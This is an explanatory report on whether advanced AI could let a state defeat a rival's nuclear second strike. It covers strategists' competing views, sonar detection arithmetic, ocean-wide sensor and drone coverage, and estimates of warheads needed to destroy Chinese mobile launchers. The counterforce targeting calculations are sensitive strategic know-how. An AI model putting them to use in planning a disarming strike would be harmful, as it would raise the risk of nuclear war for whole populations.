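Pimpale thinks only the United States or China could attempt this, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead in AI. The leader could prepare in secret, perhaps by disguising orbiting weapons as data centres, but a single spy could ruin the plan. It could instead build openly and hope its rival would give in without a war, but the rival would then have time to respond.

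A threatened state could build more silos and submarines, sabotage the leader's AI programme, or ask for a treaty. Pimpale expects the threatened state to lose a building race once the leader's costs have fallen, and sabotage to work only early on. He sees little reason for the leader to sign a treaty that helps only the lagging state. His scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work. AI seems to be reaching that level in programming early, since it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

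In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an even faster change. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would cross borders undetected to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI began to improve itself quickly.

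Aschenbrenner's precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition could win easily despite its losses, but a country attacking a nuclear power may lose its cities if it misses one missile submarine. Lieber and Press note that the coalition also had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, despite its lead. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence opening a much wider gap than the one in 1991.

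*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this argument within the "dominance doctrine". Supporters of this doctrine expect AI that does AI research to widen any lead until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A rival with a working second strike could still resist, so the doctrine needs some way to defeat retaliation.

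Some nuclear strategists share part of this view. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI gives states a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to combine location, speed and braking into a pattern so detailed that it shows whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But missile crews, unlike drivers who install the app for a discount, do all they can to avoid leaving such a trail.

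### Every weapon, and no rehearsal

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the fullest case that nuclear retaliation will remain possible. They set it out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) and at greater length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. They accept that AI will help an attacker search for submarines and launchers, but doubt it will help enough to prevent retaliation.

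The attacker has to destroy all of a state's retaliatory forces at about the same time. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Suppose a state has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If each outcome is independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 28%. By the threshold formula, the prize would have to be worth about two and a half times the damage from retaliation to justify the attack.

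However, assuming independence may overstate the defender's chances. One network of sensors would probably find most of the submarines, and it might either work everywhere or fail everywhere. If every attempt succeeded or failed together, the chance of complete success would be 95%, the same as for one submarine, but the safety of the attacker's cities would depend on a single system.

A navy can practise following one submarine, but a state cannot test a system for destroying another country's whole nuclear arsenal. Even trying out a cyberattack on an enemy's command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and then order hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons fired. Winter-Levy adds that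 when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

The defender can cheaply add to the attacker's doubt by covering roads with netting, building decoys, driving its launchers faster, sending fewer signals, or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine".

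Winter-Levy and Lalwani see an exception. An attack might work for a time if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Rivals would see an ocean filling with sensors, or thousands of interceptors going into orbit, and would have time to respond. But if a state used AI to get more information from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, its rivals might not know. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to adopt such a system than engineers take to build it. Pimpale replies that having better AI also lets the attacker answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can devise the next.

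Both sides in this dispute expect danger even if no one ever gains the ability to disarm a rival. A government that fears losing its second-strike capability may build more warheads, rely more on launch on warning, or let lower-ranking officers fire without orders from the top. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider more extreme steps, such as systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

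### A deterrent that buys time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, combines parts of both arguments. It argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that the attacker would not be certain enough of success to justify the risk. This doubt would protect the defender for a while, and the outcome after that would depend on how the defender used the time.

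The essay uses the same reasoning to explain why deterrence survived earlier weapons. Long-range missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs each threatened to upset it, but they arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust. If the United States had fielded a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI could bring several such changes at once.

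China could probably keep up. It has a smaller arsenal than Russia and a less developed mix of submarines, launchers and bombers, but it has its own AI industry. It could automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and design new weapons, which would keep Washington unsure that an attack would work. That doubt would give China more time to improve its forces and defenses, and the cycle could continue until invention slowed.

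Russia has far more warheads and, in the essay's estimate, almost no ability to compete in AI. Its position would therefore weaken each year as the leaders' economies and weapons pulled further ahead. Smaller nuclear states would fare worse, because they have fewer warheads to overwhelm a defence and depend more on their neighbours, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food.

The forecast for Russia is less certain than the one for China. Russia could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Pimpale expects the open models available to Russia in the 2030s to be several years behind the best. But he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, and Chinese companies release many of their models openly. Russia would still need enough chips to run such a model at scale, though Pimpale says China might supply them. And if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right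 that netting and decoys work even against an adversary with better AI, Russia's deterrent could last a long time without a Russian AI industry.

### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A richer rival may not need to attack the arsenal. It can make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, a method known as salami-slicing. In the essay's example, the United States wants independence for Taiwan, so it builds an overwhelming conventional force and uses propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in humiliation. It could also widen its lead through deniable automated attacks on a rival's industry and research.

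Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine was not worth a nuclear war to the United States. A state with much better AI could therefore win wars in third countries even if every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

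Winter-Levy answers that nuclear states resist pressure on the things they care about most. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success in forcing North Korea to give up anything it values. This is good evidence that wealth alone cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent on vital matters. It is weaker evidence about the lesser matters on which Goldstein and Salib expect the stronger side to win.

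Salami-slicing aims to take a vital interest through a series of lesser demands. Suppose a state values its independence at 100 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It would run almost any risk to avoid losing its independence all at once. If a rival takes it in 20 slices worth 5 each, no single slice justifies running more than a 5% risk of war. But the risk to the rival accumulates with each demand. If each carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of getting through all 20 without war would be about 36%. At 0.5% each, it would be about 90%. The rival therefore has to judge very precisely how far it can go, which the essay concedes is hard because leaders may absorb a great deal and then react violently to something minor. An AI able to predict or manipulate those leaders would help the rival, though the leaders might have AI advisers of their own.

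The essay uses the Soviet Union as a precedent for outlasting a rival without defeating it. The cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse, and the country's warheads could not prevent it. But Russia inherited the arsenal and can still retaliate, so a nuclear state in economic decline may lose its influence, and even its government, long before it loses its deterrent.

### Where the views part

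Submarines matter most to the dispute because in a surprise attack they may be the only weapons whose positions the attacker does not know. Pimpale and Aschenbrenner expect new sensors to find them, while Winter-Levy expects the size and noise of the ocean to keep hiding them. The essay says finding them may become possible, but that the attacker would still have to fire many warheads across wide stretches of sea to be sure of sinking them. Mobile launchers raise a similar question on land, where AI searching images and signals would have to deal with decoys, netting and constant movement.

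If some weapons survive, the attacker could still try to prevent retaliation by blocking the order to fire or shooting down the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that either would work well enough. The essay agrees about each alone but suggests that a combination might succeed, because a strike on command centres could delay the order for minutes or hours while the attacker searched for the surviving weapons, and missile defence would then have to stop only the missiles that remained.

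The last disagreement is about how much risk of retaliation an attacker would accept. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that a leader who could destroy 295 of an enemy's 300 weapons might see the choice very differently from one facing all 300. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war might accept the loss of a city or two. Winter-Levy thinks the amount of damage a state would accept is a political question that no technical study can settle.

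Fear of a rival's AI could also make a leader more willing to gamble, because it makes waiting seem more dangerous. Winter-Levy expects this fear to influence leaders less than the fear of retaliation, since governments know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess at what losing an AI race would mean.

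## Finding missile submarines

Missile submarines at sea are the weapons a surprise attacker is least likely to have located in advance. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs the radio waves used by radar, and it also absorbs and scatters light. According to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 study of how warming seas affect submarine detection, radio waves and light reach between a few centimetres and about 100 metres into water. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so navies search for submarines mainly with sonar.

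### How sonar works

Passive sonar uses a long row of underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher. It gives the direction of the noise but usually not the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which gives the distance too. But the echo has to travel back, so a submarine can hear the pulse from farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, and has time to leave.

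Passive sonar detects a submarine when

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

- SL, the source level, is how much noise the submarine makes.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- NL, the noise level, is the background sound of waves, rain, ships and animals, plus the listener's own machinery.
- AG, the array gain, is what the listener gains by listening in one narrow direction, which shuts out noise from elsewhere.
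- PG, the processing gain, is what computers add by analysing the signal.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out before the system reports a submarine.

All six terms are in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels multiplies the power of a sound by ten. If a listener has a noise level of 70, an array gain of 20, a processing gain of 15 and a threshold of 5, it can hear a submarine that makes 120 decibels of noise as long as the sound loses no more than 80 decibels on the way.

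The distance the sound travels before losing 80 decibels depends on how it spreads. In deep open water it first spreads in all directions, like a growing sphere, and the loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, which reaches 80 decibels at 10 km. Where the surface and the seabed, or layers of warmer and colder water, trap the sound, it spreads like a widening cylinder and loses only half as many decibels for each tenfold increase in distance.

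Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter cuts its detection range about threefold under spherical spreading, from 10 km to 3.2 km, and tenfold under cylindrical spreading. Spreading in real seas is a mix of the two. With the same 80-decibel allowance for transmission loss, simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* gave ranges from about 10 km in the Philippine Sea to 60 km in parts of the North Atlantic.

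Quieting is less useful against active sonar, because the searcher supplies the sound. A hull coating that weakens the echo by 10 decibels cuts detection range by only about 44%, assuming spherical spreading. As submarines have become quieter, navies have turned more to active sonar.

### Covering an ocean

American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). A fixed sensor that hears a submarine 10 km away covers about 314 square kilometres, so a rival would need about 127,000 of them to watch 40 million square kilometres. If each sensor had a range of only 3 km, the rival would need about 1.4 million. Both numbers rise by about a fifth because the sensors' circular areas must overlap to leave no gaps.

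The table covers submarines of different loudness, using the hypothetical listener and assuming spherical spreading. The noise levels are rough figures that *Climate Change and Military Power* takes from open sources.

| Submarine | Noise in decibels | Detection range | Sensors for 40 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1970s | 160 (estimates run from 150 to 170) | 1,000 km | 13 |
| Chinese, loudest estimate | 120 | 10 km | 127,000 |
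| Russian, 2010s | 110 | 3.2 km | 1.3 million |
| American, 2010s | 95 | 0.6 km | 40 million |

The number of sensors needed against louder boats depends heavily on the water. Where sound carries 60 km, about 3,500 would be enough against the Chinese boat in the table. The American figure changes much less, because the American boat's sound fades into the background noise before it travels far enough for the layers of the sea to trap it. Submarines this quiet are a hazard to each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic.

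AI would help mainly by increasing processing gain. Hearing the American boat at 10 km would take 25 decibels more gain, an improvement of more than 300 times. With a tenfold improvement, the search would still require about four million sensors.

Cost alone might not stop a determined state. At a hypothetical $100,000 per sensor, 127,000 sensors would cost about $13 billion and four million about $400 billion, and the automated production that Pimpale expects could reduce both figures. The sensors would also need power, repairs and a way to transmit data, and the rival would have years to watch the state install them.

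Existing undersea internet cables might help find submarines. City St George's, a London university, has described a technique that measures tiny strains in a cable's optical fibres, which turns the cable into a very long microphone. Even if a 6,000 km cable could detect a quiet submarine 10 km away on either side, it would cover only 0.3% of an area of 40 million square kilometres. Such a cable could detect a submarine crossing from one part of an ocean to another, but would be little help in tracking it afterwards.

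Mobile hunters can cover more water, but they take time. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels, looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters. To make the search easy, he assumes that each missile submarine stays in its own region of 600,000 square kilometres and that the Americans know the boundaries. He also assumes that they detect everything within 10 km, never raise a false alarm and face no opposition.

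Two hunters moving at 10 km an hour sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they cover one region in about 63 days. They would find a stationary missile submarine in that time, but a moving one can slip into water they have already searched, so their chance of finding it within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63). The hunters have about a 95% chance of finding a given boat within 180 days and a 77% chance of finding all five. Within 60 days, the chances are about 61% and just under 10%.

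If the detection range were 3.2 km, reaching 95% would take about 570 days. American patrol areas are at least ten times larger than these home waters, so the search there would take at least ten times longer again. A state with only one boat at sea has less protection, because the hunters need to succeed only once. Britain has only one boat at sea, though that boat can use far more than 600,000 square kilometres of ocean.

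### From hearing one boat to sinking them all

After detecting a possible missile submarine, a searcher has to identify it, since it could be a freighter, a whale, an attack submarine or a decoy. The searcher then has to track the submarine until the order to attack comes, and get a weapon to it before it moves away. Passive sensors usually supply the first alert and a bearing, and other systems then use active sonar to fix the position (*Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance*, 2025), but by then the submarine has probably heard the sonar pulse.

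A larger search produces more false alarms, which make real submarines harder to identify. If 127,000 sensors each check for a submarine once a minute, they make about 183 million checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the network produces about 183 false alarms a day, while there may be ten submarines at sea. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the sensors miss more quiet submarines.

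Tracking is harder still. A submarine that can move at 10 km an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres three hours after a searcher loses it, and about 180,000 square kilometres after a day. Following the submarine closely avoids this problem, but passive sonar gives the follower only the direction of the noise. To work out the distance, the follower has to change course and take more bearings, so it must be faster than its target while staying quiet.

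In a disarming strike, the attacker has to detect, identify, track and destroy every boat at nearly the same time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that an attack on one boat could alert the rest of the fleet, which would then take countermeasures, and might also trigger escalation. If there are five submarines and the twenty steps (four for each submarine) are independent, the attacker needs a 99.5% chance of success at each step to have a 90% chance of sinking all five.

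### What AI can add

AI can improve signal processing and sensor fusion in the search for submarines. Neural networks trained on recordings can pick out a submarine's sound better than older software, and AI could combine weak evidence from many sensors into one track.

Sensor fusion works best when the system combines the sensors' raw recordings before checking for a submarine. This requires sending far more data than a short contact report, and underwater links carry little data. If each sensor checks its own recording and sends only the result, the messages are small, but the faintest evidence is lost.

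Stefanick reports that neural networks have been most successful when combined with models of ocean physics, and that they still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote, but software can recover only the information that reaches the microphone. The sea also scrambles sound over time and distance, which limits what longer recordings and longer arrays can add. Even with unlimited computing power, a tracking program can lose its target once false alarms are dense enough.

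An enemy can also add noise on purpose. Jamming can drown out a submarine's sound or cut the links between sensors. Decoys that play recordings of submarines work especially well in shallow water, where sound loses the high frequencies that would help a listener tell a recording from a real boat. Generative AI could make the recordings more convincing, though Stefanick expects this to improve a simple trick rather than revolutionize it.

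The defender also has an advantage in data. A navy can record its own waters for years and check the recordings against what it knows was there, but an attacker may have few recordings of the submarines it most needs to recognise. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, raised this problem about Chinese articles that claim an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and extensive data on the sounds its targets make.

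### Underwater drones

Drones could replace scarce attack submarines, and AI could let them work without a human operator. The drones' main weakness is their limited energy supply. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone that, with an improved hydrogen power system, could travel 560 km at 19 km an hour or about 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour. At the slower speed it would last about 12 days, while British missile submarines now stay out for 150 to 200 days.

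Following one boat for a whole patrol would therefore take a relay of more than a dozen drones. Nobody knows where the boat will be at each handover, so replacements would have to wait everywhere the boat might be. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal to another 10 km away. Spacing them 10 km apart across 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones, with many more in repair or in transit. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on station, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate. A signal loud enough to carry 10 km could also alert the submarine.

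Large drones have also been slow to arrive. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca is about five years late and that the Manta Ray, a Pentagon research project, may be a decade from operational use. AI that speeds up engineering could shorten those delays.

Drones are easier to use near home, where they can recharge and connect to cables from shore. Russia's Surrogat, a drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km, is meant to imitate a submarine and to search with active sonar, a task that would be dangerous for a submarine trying to hide. If both sides get better drones, the side protecting its submarines will probably benefit first.

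### Will the oceans become transparent?

The most thorough recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, would improve detection. Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

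Sanchez used order-of-magnitude calculations. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, his earlier summary, gives his reasons for rejecting the other technologies. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not remove the current obstacles to detection. Stefanick's discussion of magnetic sensors helps explain why. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance fades with the cube of the distance. Ordinary detectors can detect it at about 1 km, so a quantum sensor that worked at 6 km, as some have claimed, would have to be 216 times as sensitive. A detector that sensitive would also be easier to fool with decoys.

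Finding submarines with space-based sensors or lidar, which measures reflected laser light, would require advances that Sanchez finds implausible. Stefanick estimates that a satellite using lidar to detect submarines would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the power of a small laser weapon. Clouds, which cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait, would block the laser. Radar works through clouds and can sometimes detect the surface traces of a submarine's wake, but those traces are very weak when the submarine is deep and slow, as missile submarines on patrol usually are.

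Sanchez judged the AI methods by unclassified research, so a navy might have something better. But given the 25-decibel gap in the example above, only a very large secret advance would change his conclusion about the quietest boats.

Bruce Jones and David Victor reach a similar conclusion in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026). They examine the "kill web", a network of linked sensors and weapons that AI helps to run. Such networks have made it much harder to hide on land and in the air. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that the physics of water limits these networks so sharply that stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor that physics restricts how far and how fast an underwater drone can go and how much it can communicate. Stefanick and Jones belong to the same Brookings centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence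 than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University reached the opposite conclusion in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). They judged it at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, that the oceans would be transparent by the 2050s. They expected future countermeasures to achieve far less than Western navies did during the Cold War, when they made their submarines quieter by orders of magnitude. Countermeasures would reduce the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

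The Australian team is probably right that quieting has little further to go. Stefanick and *Climate Change and Military Power* both expect only small further gains. But a submarine already close to the background noise does not need to become much quieter to stay hidden. The team also assessed broad areas of future science instead of particular sensors, using Intelfuze, software that helps intelligence analysts combine uncertain and sometimes speculative evidence into probabilities. This lets the study allow for inventions that Sanchez could not have tested, but no one can check its forecast against a detection range.

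The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, partly because Stefanick looks about 20 years ahead, to around 2045, while the Australian team looks at the 2050s. Stefanick also asks whether an enemy could track and destroy a fleet, which is harder than detecting a submarine. David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, disagrees with him more directly. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks AI that learns to predict where submarines will go could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. But radar had an advantage, since radio waves pass through air much more easily than through seawater.

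Climate change may also make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares sonar conditions in 1970–1999 with those expected in 2070–2099 under a high-emissions scenario. Detection ranges shrink in most of the areas it covers. For a submarine 200 metres down beyond the Bay of Biscay, the range of passive sonar falls from 60 km to less than 20 km, so a fixed network would need at least nine times as many sensors. In the Philippine Sea, the range falls from about 10 km to 7 km.

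The effect varies with depth and location. At a depth of 100 metres beyond the Bay of Biscay, the detection range grows from about 10 km to almost 100 km, so a submarine would have to stay deep to avoid being found. At the same depth in the Sea of Japan, it grows from 10 km to about 45 km, which would make North Korea's noisy, shallow-diving submarines easier to find. The range does not change significantly in the South China Sea. These results assume that noise levels and sonar technology stay the same, and they describe the end of the century, so they have little bearing on the next 20 years.

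### When the hunters won

Submarines have not always been safe. In the 1950s the United States began laying lines of microphones on the ocean floor, and over the following decades the network became good enough to identify individual Soviet submarines. The table above shows why a few listening posts could cover a large area of ocean. Actual detection ranges reached several hundred kilometres against the noisy submarines of the 1970s.

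American attack submarines could then follow the Soviet boats closely. The American submarines were quieter and could hear the Soviet boats without being heard, so they could keep changing course to measure the distance to them. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He believed the Navy could have done serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

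The advantage did not last. Soviet submarines became much quieter in the 1980s, and the Soviet Navy kept its missile boats in defended waters near home. The United States planned to send attack submarines into those waters to hunt them. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 by 2022. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic lead it once had. Still, the episode shows that a large fleet can be vulnerable for years if it is noisy and its enemy is quiet.

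### China's submarines in guarded waters

China's Type 094 submarines are the nearest modern equivalent. Open-source estimates put the noise of Chinese nuclear submarines at 110–120 decibels, compared with about 95 for American ones. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged the Type 094 easier to detect than Russia's Akula, a 1980s attack submarine. Chinese sources say the newer version, the 094A, is quieter. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the boats were already quiet enough that the Navy could not count on finding them once a crisis began. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

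Following a missile submarine as it leaves port is the attacker's best option because it avoids the search. But the follower has to wait near the Chinese bases, where China can concentrate its own sensors. The missile submarines can also stay close to home in protected areas, which strategists call bastions, in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. The newer JL-3 missile can reach more of the United States from there than its predecessor could.

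Forces that hunt missile submarines in a bastion are themselves at risk of being hunted. In *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), the director of US naval intelligence told a congressional commission that one aim of China's undersea forces was to protect missile submarines. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same commission that China had designed its undersea build-up to undermine American superiority. China has laid sensors on the seabed, keeps large stocks of mines, and can use aircraft and active sonar freely under the protection of its own air defences.

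Stefanick treats this as two simultaneous searches. Each side's chance of finding the other first is its detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. If an American submarine would take an average of 60 days to find a Chinese submarine, and Chinese sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the American one, the Chinese side has a 75% chance of succeeding first. More Chinese sensors would raise that chance. Even if an American submarine finds a Chinese one and follows it, the Chinese submarine can lead it past sensors on the seabed.

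Conditions in the water also make submarines harder to hear. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. Near Hainan, where China has a submarine base, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels, about as much as the 25-decibel difference between the Chinese and American boats in the table.

The boats would be easier to detect if they left home waters. The main exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific is the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. A Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimated that American seabed arrays there could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. Several arrays could therefore cover the strait against a fast submarine, but might miss a slow one.

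The United States would also have to divert attack submarines from other missions. About half of its 50 attack submarines were in the Pacific in 2022, so sending ten into the bastions would use around 40% of the Pacific force. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would want the same submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its own. Submarines hunting other Chinese vessels nearby might still threaten the missile submarines, and Beijing could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. Even if the United States found and sank every Chinese missile submarine, China would still have its land-based missiles, which carry most of its warheads.

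## Finding missile launchers on land

The attacker's problem on land is almost the reverse of the one at sea. A satellite can photograph a mobile launcher from hundreds of kilometres away, but the launcher may have driven off by the time a weapon arrives.

### How far a launcher can get

As with a lost submarine, the attacker has to cover a circle whose radius is the launcher's speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. At 60 km/h, that circle covers 314 square kilometres after ten minutes and 2,827 after half an hour. If one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 11 warheads after ten minutes and 100 after half an hour. Both numbers rise by about a fifth because the areas covered by the warheads have to overlap, as they do for undersea sensors.

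A launcher can move away between its last sighting and the warhead's landing. In that time, the attacker has to send the image to the ground, recognise the launcher in it, decide to attack and aim a missile, and the missile has to fly to its target. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) assumes a 14-minute flight for a missile fired by an American submarine 4,000 km away. The table adds this flight time to various delays before firing. It keeps the speed of 60 km/h and the 3 km radius, and ignores the overlap.

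| Delay before firing | Total time out of sight | Warheads needed on open ground | Warheads needed on a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74 minutes | 608 | 25 |
| 15 minutes | 29 minutes | 93 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 40 | 7 |
| None | 14 minutes | 22 | 5 |

If AI analysis cut the delay from an hour to five minutes, the attacker would need 40 warheads per launcher on open ground instead of 608. Even with instant analysis, the attacker would need 22, because the launcher could move while the missile was in flight. Reducing the number further would require sending the missile the launcher's new position during the flight. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. A ballistic missile's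 warheads also cannot steer after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight.

A launcher confined to one road is easier to attack because it can only go forwards or back, so the number of warheads needed grows in proportion to the time it has to move, not the square of that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker needs between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them.

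Tunnels can help the attacker or the defender. If a satellite tracks a launcher into a tunnel, the launcher stops moving away and the attacker knows where to aim. But an attacker that does not know which tunnels hold launchers has to attack them all, and each may have several entrances.

Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy one launcher for the DF-31, China's first road-mobile missile able to reach the United States. The missile and its vehicle weigh about 56 tonnes, close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. Li assumed that the attacker knew each launcher's position when firing its warheads, that the launchers were already moving, and that the surrounding area had the average Chinese density of roads. Two warheads would be enough for a launcher moving at 20 km/h, the limit on the poorest standard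 roads in rough country. At 40 km/h it would take eight, or 16 where roads were dense. At 90 km/h, which Li thought technically challenging for such a vehicle, it would take 40 to 80.

Li expected China to have about 20 mobile launchers, and the United States then had 1,632 warheads of one submarine-launched type alone. He concluded that movement by itself would not save the force. China now has roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Destroying them would take 2,080 warheads at 16 per launcher, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed, but only 260 at two per launcher. The number needed per launcher depends on how fast the launchers move and whether the attacker knows where they start.

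### Keeping a launcher in view

An attacker would not need to search for a launcher it never lost sight of. Satellite cameras cannot watch a launcher continuously, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both conditions are met for about 30% of the hours over land. In 2021, the four American submarine and bomber bases they checked were all visible at the same time for less than 1% of the year.

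Radar works at night and through cloud. One kind makes images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by the small shift they cause in the frequency of the echo. Li assessed the second kind using an American plan for 21 satellites. In theory, each satellite could follow a point on the ground for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. But the radar needs a clear line to the vehicle. Li calculated that on a street lined with three-storey buildings, the satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher that kept close to the buildings. The chance was slightly higher in hills and almost zero on a road lined with trees. A driver could also avoid detection by stopping, since the radar detects only movement.

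Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a similar constellation of 21 satellites, which would have cost $66–95 billion over 20 years. It could have made detailed images of a given area 20–40% of the time. Covering the area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites. The average wait for an image was seven minutes. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could have reached any point within an area of 154 square kilometres, where the radar would have had to distinguish it from other traffic again.

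Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study. But each can search only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one of the larger satellites would take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The cost of searching a given area has therefore fallen much less. The main gain is that many small satellites pass overhead more often.

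In *Hide and Seek* (2021), his doctoral thesis at MIT, the nuclear engineer Thomas MacDonald modelled the whole task of targeting a mobile launcher, from detecting it to covering its possible positions with warheads. He found that tracking launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that are cheap or already available could defeat the system. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he considered several kinds of sensor working together. He argued that other researchers had assumed the launchers would be badly operated, and that simple changes in how crews use them were enough to keep them safe at the time.

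Lieber and Press were more optimistic about the attacker's chances in their 2017 article, but they modelled North Korea, which is small enough that radar drones flying outside its airspace can cover much of it. Drones flying outside Chinese or Russian airspace could not cover much of either country's interior.

### What AI can recognise

AI helps most by recognising launchers in images, because satellites collect far more pictures than analysts can study. The Pentagon has trained programs to search satellite images for signs that North Korea is preparing to launch a missile. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes AI combining radar and optical images to give almost constant surveillance of the globe.

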